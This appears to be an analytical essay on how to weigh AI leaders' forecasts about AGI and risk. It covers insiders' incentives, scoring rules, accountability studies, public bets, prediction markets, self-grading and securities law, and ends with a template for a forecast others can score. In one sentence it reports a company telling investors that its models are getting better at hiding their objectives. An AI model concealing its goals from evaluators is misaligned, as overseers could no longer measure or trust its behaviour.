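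People who leave a company are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them fear a catastrophe. If 20 percent of those 100 resign in a year, and 5 percent of the other employees do, then 20 people who fear a catastrophe leave, along with 45 who don't. Those who fear a catastrophe make up 10 percent of the staff but 31 percent of the leavers. Their share will be higher still among leavers who call a reporter, because people who left for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, have no reason to call one.

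A stronger study would follow every researcher who joined or left an AI company and compare what they said before and after the move. Academics who join are as informative as employees who leave. If the academics' timelines shorten in the year after they receive shares, they may have learned something inside the company, or they may have started to believe what benefits them financially. Checking their new forecasts against events could help distinguish these explanations.

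### Spending, shares and pensions

Economists often give more weight to costly actions than to statements. According to Mills, Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. The total commitment is nearly six times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand.

Suppose a contract would lose a company $100 billion if demand fails and make a profit of $40 billion if it arrives. The company should sign only if it puts the chance of enough demand above 71 percent, since 0.71 × $40 billion is about the same as 0.29 × $100 billion. Although executives are risking mostly other people's money, one who signs many such contracts probably expects AI to keep selling. But a company could fill its data centres without AGI, with customers who use AI to write software and answer letters, so the contracts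 are much better evidence about expected revenue than about the date of AGI.

Share sales are closer to a personal bet. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. These figures can be used to argue either that employees doubt the company's prospects or that they believe in them. Someone with nearly all her wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of her shares even if she expects AGI next year.

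Giving money away would weaken the financial motive. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If they do, each will personally gain only a fifth as much from a higher share price. But a fifth of a founder's stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is still a fortune, and a person who plans to give billions to causes he cares about may want to have as much to give as possible.

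It makes sense for most researchers who fear human extinction to save for retirement. Someone who accepts a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade still has reason to plan for the 90 percent chance that it doesn't happen. Ordinary personal plans would contradict only a belief that extinction is nearly certain, which few of these researchers express.

Forfeiting money is the most convincing of these actions because it is hard to explain by greed. It shows that a person means what they say, but not that they are right, since plenty of people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

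### Google DeepMind in October and November

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

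These statements could both be true, though they sound contradictory. Suppose a lab's models improved by 10 points a year when people did all the research. As the easy ideas run out, people contribute only 6 points a year, and AI contributes the other 4. AI is then a major factor in the gains, but the pace hasn't changed. The two statements may also be about different things. The News International's headline linked self-improvement to faster Gemini releases, and a lab can release models more often without capability rising any faster.

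The explanations of particular gains are harder to reconcile. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included Argon's score, he was crediting AI for a result his company had attributed to computing power and organisation a month earlier. If he meant progress since October, the two explanations don't conflict.

Incentives don't help to choose between these readings. Google had reason to sound unalarming in October, soon after rival executives had cited self-improving AI as a reason to slow down, and reason to sound as advanced as its competitors in November. A listener could have accused the company of spin on either occasion, whatever it said. Publishing the capability index every month, with an estimate of how much AI-run research contributed to each model, would help far more.

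### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered another reason why people connected to a technology differ in how sure they sound in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the assumptions behind them and had doubts. Officials and managers who were committed to the missiles, but hadn't done the measurements, were the most confident. People who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had the most doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", after the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

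Some statements about AI fit this pattern. Amodei acknowledges that powerful AI may be considerably further off than a year or two, whereas Masayoshi Son, who finances data centres, said AGI was coming "very, very soon". Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives. Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, dismisses extinction as science fiction. But anyone can produce such a pattern by picking quotations, and some people who build AI are as sure of themselves as Ng.

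Anthropic's survey doesn't settle the question either, because it compared the company's staff with the public, most of whom are at the distant end of MacKenzie's graph. It didn't include a group of committed outsiders, such as investors and large customers. A proper test would ask engineers, investors and critics for a range of dates and compare the widths of the ranges.

People who build models can also trust them too much. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and argued in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' faults than scientists who worked nearby, because they were so personally committed to the models. An AI researcher who has spent years on one method may miss its faults for the same reason.

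If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies to AI, chief executives are probably closer to his managers than to his engineers. They would then sound surer than their staff without lying, because caveats are dropped as information passes up to them. An executive's private knowledge comes mostly from the company's researchers, so if he is much more certain than they are, private knowledge can't explain the difference.

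### How large a discount?

When a group has a forecasting record, the size of its past errors is a better guide than its motives. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict takes one to three times as long as they say. Applying this to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. The early end stays at two years because some of these forecasts were right on time. Extending the rule from forecasts of months to forecasts of years is a guess, since errors may grow or shrink over longer periods.

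This correction already accounts for any self-interest that contributed to the earlier errors, so a listener who lengthens the forecast and then adds a few more years because Hassabis runs an AI company corrects for the same bias twice.

Risk estimates can't be corrected using a track record, so a listener can instead look for people with different interests. Someone who ignored Hubinger because he works for Anthropic, and Ng because he invests in start-ups, would still have the 2023 survey of AI authors, whose median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Many of those authors work for companies or depend on grants, but they answered anonymously and had little to gain from any particular number. Ignoring Hubinger and Ng removes both the alarming estimate and the reassuring one, and still leaves a risk that most people would consider far too high.

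## Would keeping score change what people say?

Adjusting an executive's forecast for his past errors doesn't stop him from exaggerating the next one. A public score might, if a bad score hurts him more than a bold forecast helps him.

### The price of saying 90 percent

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

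Suppose a researcher believes there is a 30 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, under a definition everyone accepts.

- If she says 30 percent, she will score 0.49 if AGI arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't. By her own estimate of the odds, she expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, which is 0.21.
- If she says 90 percent, she will score 0.01 or 0.81, and she expects 0.57.

Exaggerating adds 0.36 to her average penalty, the square of the 0.6 she added to her probability. In general, anyone who believes the probability is p but states q expects an extra penalty of (q − p)².

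Let w be the money or standing she loses for each full point of Brier loss, and b the value to her of the attention she gets from saying 90 percent. Scoring deters the bold claim only if 0.36w is greater than b. If the attention brings her $20,000 in speaking fees, w must be more than about $55,600. Very few people who talk about AI in public stand to lose that much from a score.

A long wait raises the required w. If the claim concerned 2036 and she valued money 10 percent less for each year of delay, w would have to be about $144,000. If there were also only an even chance that anyone would still be checking, w would have to be $288,000.

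A small exaggeration adds little to a forecaster's expected loss. If she believes the chance is 30 percent, saying 40 adds only 0.01. Suppose w, the penalty per unit of loss, is $100,000 and every percentage point she adds earns her $500. Her best choice is then to say 55 percent, which earns $12,500 and costs $6,250. Saying 90 percent would earn $30,000 but cost $36,000. Even if w were $500,000, she would still do best by adding five points.

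Brier scores do little to discourage people from misstating their estimates of catastrophe, because misstating a small probability adds little to the expected penalty. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent and says 10 percent adds 0.0081 to their expected loss. Someone who believes it is 5 percent and says zero adds 0.0025. A logarithmic scoring rule would be much tougher on the second person, because it gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens. That would help with smaller disasters, but not with extinction, since no one would be left to keep score.

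Forecasts by AI systems could provide an earlier check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one system how likely it was that Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7 percent. Another system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. A reporter could get a similar second opinion on a claim about AGI before printing it. But forecasters who agree may all be making the same mistake, and none of them has access to what a company's own researchers have seen. Penalizing people for departing from the AI forecasts would also bring back the pressure to move their predictions toward the consensus.

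### Answering to an audience

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research in 1999 on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to someone else. They found that it sometimes improves judgement, sometimes does nothing and sometimes makes it worse. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't help. People think more self-critically when they respect the audience, don't know what it wants to hear, and haven't yet committed themselves to a position.

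In an experiment, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a model which predicts that people who know their audience's views will simply move toward them, while people who have already taken a position will put most of their effort into defending it. Tetlock told Beck that the shift toward an audience's views can be like an elastic band, because people snap back when the audience leaves.

AI executives usually face the wrong conditions. A chief executive at an investors' conference knows what his listeners hope for, and one who has already publicly predicted "2028" has a position to defend. He also answers to several audiences. *Do the Right Thing*, a study that put advertising professionals through a simulated meeting, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate. An executive would therefore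 have to weigh a score against the demands of shareholders and staff.

The best evidence for scoring comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament on world events in 2014 and 2015. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, recruited 1,850 people to forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They told one group that only accuracy counted, another that only the quality of their reasoning counted, and a third that both did. They held a fourth group accountable for neither.

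| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 0.21 |

(Chang and colleagues used a scale that runs to 2, so the table halves their figures.) The comparison with the last group is the least reliable, because its members joined in a different way and received neither training nor feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained people held accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones. The other comparisons are more reliable because people were randomly assigned to those groups. People held accountable for their reasoning had one advantage, in that their written explanations did more to improve readers' forecasts.

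The tournament showed that scoring can make people more accurate when they have no reason to mislead anyone. None of the participants was using their forecasts to raise money, so it didn't test whether scoring would restrain someone who could gain a billion dollars by misleading people.

Tournaments can find good forecasters. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) described how the Good Judgment Project won a stage of a forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The project put its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, and they did just as well the next year, which luck alone would not explain. Tetlock and colleagues also conjectured that people on opposite sides of a polarised debate would make more careful claims once they joined a tournament.

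### First prizes, silence and heeded warnings

A proper scoring rule stops encouraging honest forecasts if only the best score wins a prize. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80 and 90 percent. If both are honest, the first will win only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20 percent likely. If she says 95 percent instead, she will win if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80 percent. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that people who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent.

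Some forecasters choose their entries to improve their chance of a high rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data-science site Kaggle. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The title of superforecaster is also a prize for rank.

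Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy, and they propose a lottery in which better scores raise the chance of winning. With two entrants, each starts with a 50 percent chance and gains or loses half the difference between their scores. The forecaster who believes 80 percent would then expect a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she said 80, and 49.4 percent if she said 95. Honesty improves her chance by only about one percentage point, and the worse forecaster often wins. Over many independent questions the better forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but the arrival date of AGI is a single question.

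Lichtendahl and other colleagues found in 2013 that, in one model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so the average gives it too much weight. More sophisticated methods of combining forecasts can correct this without anyone misreporting.

People can also avoid a score by saying nothing. Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part in his long study of political experts. Under the Brier score, a researcher who believes an event has a 30 percent chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.21, while a colleague who stays silent gets none. A grader could treat silence as a forecast of 50 percent, which always scores 0.25, so that the honest researcher expects the smaller penalty. This would be unfair to people who have no view. Vague forecasts pose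 a similar problem, because someone has to assign them a number.

Warnings are the hardest predictions to score fairly, because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose a researcher says there is an 80 percent chance that AI agents will cause $1 billion in damage next year. Companies believe her and fix their security, and the damage doesn't occur. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64, while a colleague who said 10 percent gets 0.01.

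A forecaster could protect herself by giving two forecasts, 80 percent if companies do nothing and 10 percent if they act. The grader would score only the one whose condition came true. But if she expects companies to act, she can raise the first figure, which is the one that makes the news, to 99 percent without expecting it to hurt her score. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet in 2027 raises the same problem, because he is asking for measures that would help prevent it.

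### Bets and markets

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person has risen at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year.

At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance is above 20 percent and Moll's side if it is below. Taking the bet therefore shows only whether each person's estimate is above or below 20 percent, and MacAskill's could be 25 percent or 90 percent.

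The odds can mislead in other ways. If explosive growth made everyone so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to the winner, a purely self-interested person would take MacAskill's side only if he thought the chance was above 33 percent. A person can also bet on something he thinks unlikely because he would especially need the money if it happened. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor describes his stake as a hedge because he would use the winnings to organise resistance to weakened AI companies.

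Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a better-known bet, with smaller consequences. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. If AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Otherwise, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Going by the money alone, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

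But both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. They wanted a public test of their views, and they mostly got one. A panel of judges with broad discretion will have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre.

Marcus has had less success getting Elon Musk to bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's optimism about AGI. When Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. That October, Mind Matters quoted Marcus as saying that his $1 million offer still stood.

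Musk's silence doesn't prove that he disbelieved his forecast. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus (2024) admitted that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place, because Musk would have lost if AI failed at even one intellectual task that the best humans could do. Musk was worth around $200 billion, so the $10 million stake was about the same share of his wealth as $5 is for someone with $100,000. A stake large enough to make him forecast carefully would bankrupt almost anyone who bet against him and lost.

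People confident enough to bet on a prediction can still be wrong. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet "up to 100k" that a project called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, with AGI defined as the ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast false. On the sceptical side, Matthew Barnett and a partner bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by the end of 2025. The written list made it hard to explain away a mistake, and in a comment in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors says they will very probably lose and that "my AI timelines were simply too long".

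Prediction markets let thousands of people bet against each other, and the price gives a rough probability. Alexander writes that in the past year these markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry. A reader can compare the market's price with an executive's claim, but the executive loses nothing unless he trades. If he did trade, he might profit from making announcements that move the price.

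Prices for distant events are also easy to misread. Suppose a contract will pay $1 if AGI arrives by 2040, and the true chance is 90 percent. A trader who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere would pay only about 45 cents for it today, unless the market paid interest on her money. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the chance was about 45 percent.

### Scorecards and graders

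The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded himself every year since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the summer of 2026, he settled seven of them early and retired his long prediction tables (Brooks, 2026). One of the seven was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. He relaxed the test in his opponents' favour by counting taxis that remote staff sometimes help. Waymo, the market leader, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he judged that it couldn't reach 50 in 2027.

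Brooks words many of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them hard to get wrong. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when the years arrive. Someone who expects an event in 2060 can write "no earlier than 2032" and get the same score as someone who expects it in 2033. Giving a probability for each date would distinguish the two forecasts. Brooks does admit errors, including a prediction that regular suborbital tourist flights would begin by 2026, and he discloses that he runs a company that sells warehouse robots.

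In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some of his verdicts, such as calling GPT-5 underwhelming, depend on taste. The State of AI Report limits its discretion by never editing a prediction after publication and printing a reason beside each verdict.

AI systems could do much of the scoring for people who won't grade their own forecasts. A program could search every interview an executive has given and list all the forecasts, including the dull ones, which would remove the bias of checking only famous predictions. Judging the forecasts is harder. At AI Forecast Ledger, two AI models independently checked the verdict on Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast, but both used the site's own test, the number of radiologists, so the second model was no protection against a bad test.

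AI graders may also take advertising at face value. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asked two AI models whether AI could yet make a decent visual novel, a simple story-based game, from a one-paragraph prompt. Both answered that it probably could, and cited games advertised as made almost entirely with AI. The forecaster suspected that people had done much more of the work than the sellers admitted.

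More simply, journalists could print a speaker's record next to the new forecast. A story about Musk's date for superintelligence might add that an earlier date of his has already passed. This changes the other side of the inequality by reducing b, the value of the attention, instead of waiting years to impose a penalty. It also reaches people who ignore bets and tournaments. Executives could respond by favouring podcasts and their own blogs, and a hostile reporter could quote only the misses.

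### What the law punishes

American investors can sue a company that misleads them about its present business, but forecasts have more legal protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements". FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* explains that, to qualify, a statement must be of the right kind, come from an eligible speaker, include certain information and fall outside a list of exclusions. A company can generally defeat a private suit if it attached meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

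Speakers eligible for the safe harbour include companies that must file regular public reports and people speaking for them, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. Private companies such as OpenAI are not eligible, but a related court-developed doctrine, "bespeaks caution", gives them similar protection if they include enough warnings, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024).

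The safe harbour in the U.S. Code doesn't cover statements "made in connection with an initial public offering", so the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus lacked this protection. Forecasts the company makes now that its shares are trading can qualify. Stricter liability doesn't necessarily produce clearer forecasts, because a company that fears a lawsuit can use hedged wording such as "could pose", as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

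Courts also excuse "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Tesla used this defence, among others, when shareholders sued over its claims about self-driving cars, and a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024. The defence gives speakers a legal reason to prefer vague predictions, which nobody can score, over specific ones. "AGI will transform civilisation" is probably puffery, while "a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2028" could more easily be used against the speaker in court.

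Regulators have had more success with false claims about what AI already does than with forecasts. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. Investigators can check claims like these by examining the software, but to show that a forecast was fraudulent, they would usually need evidence of what the speaker believed.

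One rule does require people to vouch for their beliefs. After the dot-com crash, investigators found that some stock analysts had privately mocked shares they were recommending to the public. In 2003 the SEC began requiring analysts to certify in each research report that the views in it accurately reflect their own, and to say whether any of their pay was tied to those views.

A newspaper or conference could ask AI forecasters for the same statement without waiting for a law. The statement would address only deliberate misreporting, since a person who has come to believe what benefits him can sign it honestly. Disclosing pay would reveal little about a chief executive, whose shareholdings are already known, but more about a professor with an undisclosed consulting contract.

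Disclosure can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

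| Instrument | What it punishes | Whom it reaches | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bets | Losing on agreed terms | People willing to bet | Ignoring the offer, staking little |
| Prediction markets | Trading at bad prices | Traders | Not trading |
| Tournaments | Inaccurate probabilities | Volunteers | Staying out, playing for rank |
| Self-grading | Errors the author admits | Conscientious authors | Easy tests, lenient verdicts |
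| AI graders | Missed public forecasts | Anyone who speaks in public | Vague wording |
| Records in news stories | Past misses | Anyone in the news | Friendlier outlets |
| Securities law | Misleading investors | Companies and their officers | Warnings, puffery |
| Certification | Stating views one doesn't hold | Stock analysts, for now | Coming to believe what pays |

### A claim that others can score

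The growth bet shows how much detail a clear forecast needs. MacAskill and Moll named the official data series they would use. They measured growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count, and they agreed to count only humans in the population even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for a later estimate. They were less careful about disputes and payment. They haven't yet chosen the arbiter who would settle disputes, and payment depends on honour.

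A researcher who thinks that "AI will soon do remote work as well as people" could restate that as a claim that can be scored.

| Part | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI system on sale to the public attempts 200 freelance jobs that each took a person at least 100 hours. Clients, who don't know who did the work, accept the AI's results at least as often as the human's. If the totals differ by fewer than five jobs, the judge repeats the test with 200 new ones. | Replaces "as well as people" with a count and settles close calls |
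| Date | 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test by then, the judge runs it within three months on the best system that was on sale. | Stops a missing test from rescuing the speaker |
| Probability | 30 percent | Allows a Brier score |
| Judge | A named evaluation group that takes no money from AI companies and draws the jobs at random, with a named replacement | Keeps the speaker from choosing the jobs or the verdict |
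| Declared interests | "I work for an AI company and own about $2 million of its shares. I have no bet on the outcome." | Tells readers what to check |

She will score 0.49 if the AI system passes and 0.09 if it fails. A single result is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, so she should make a dozen such claims with dates in the next year or two. She should also add a paragraph of reasons, since the explanations in Chang and colleagues' tournament helped other people forecast better.

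Few speakers will volunteer all this in an interview, but an interviewer can get the most important parts by asking exactly what would have to happen, by what date, and how likely the speaker thinks it is.
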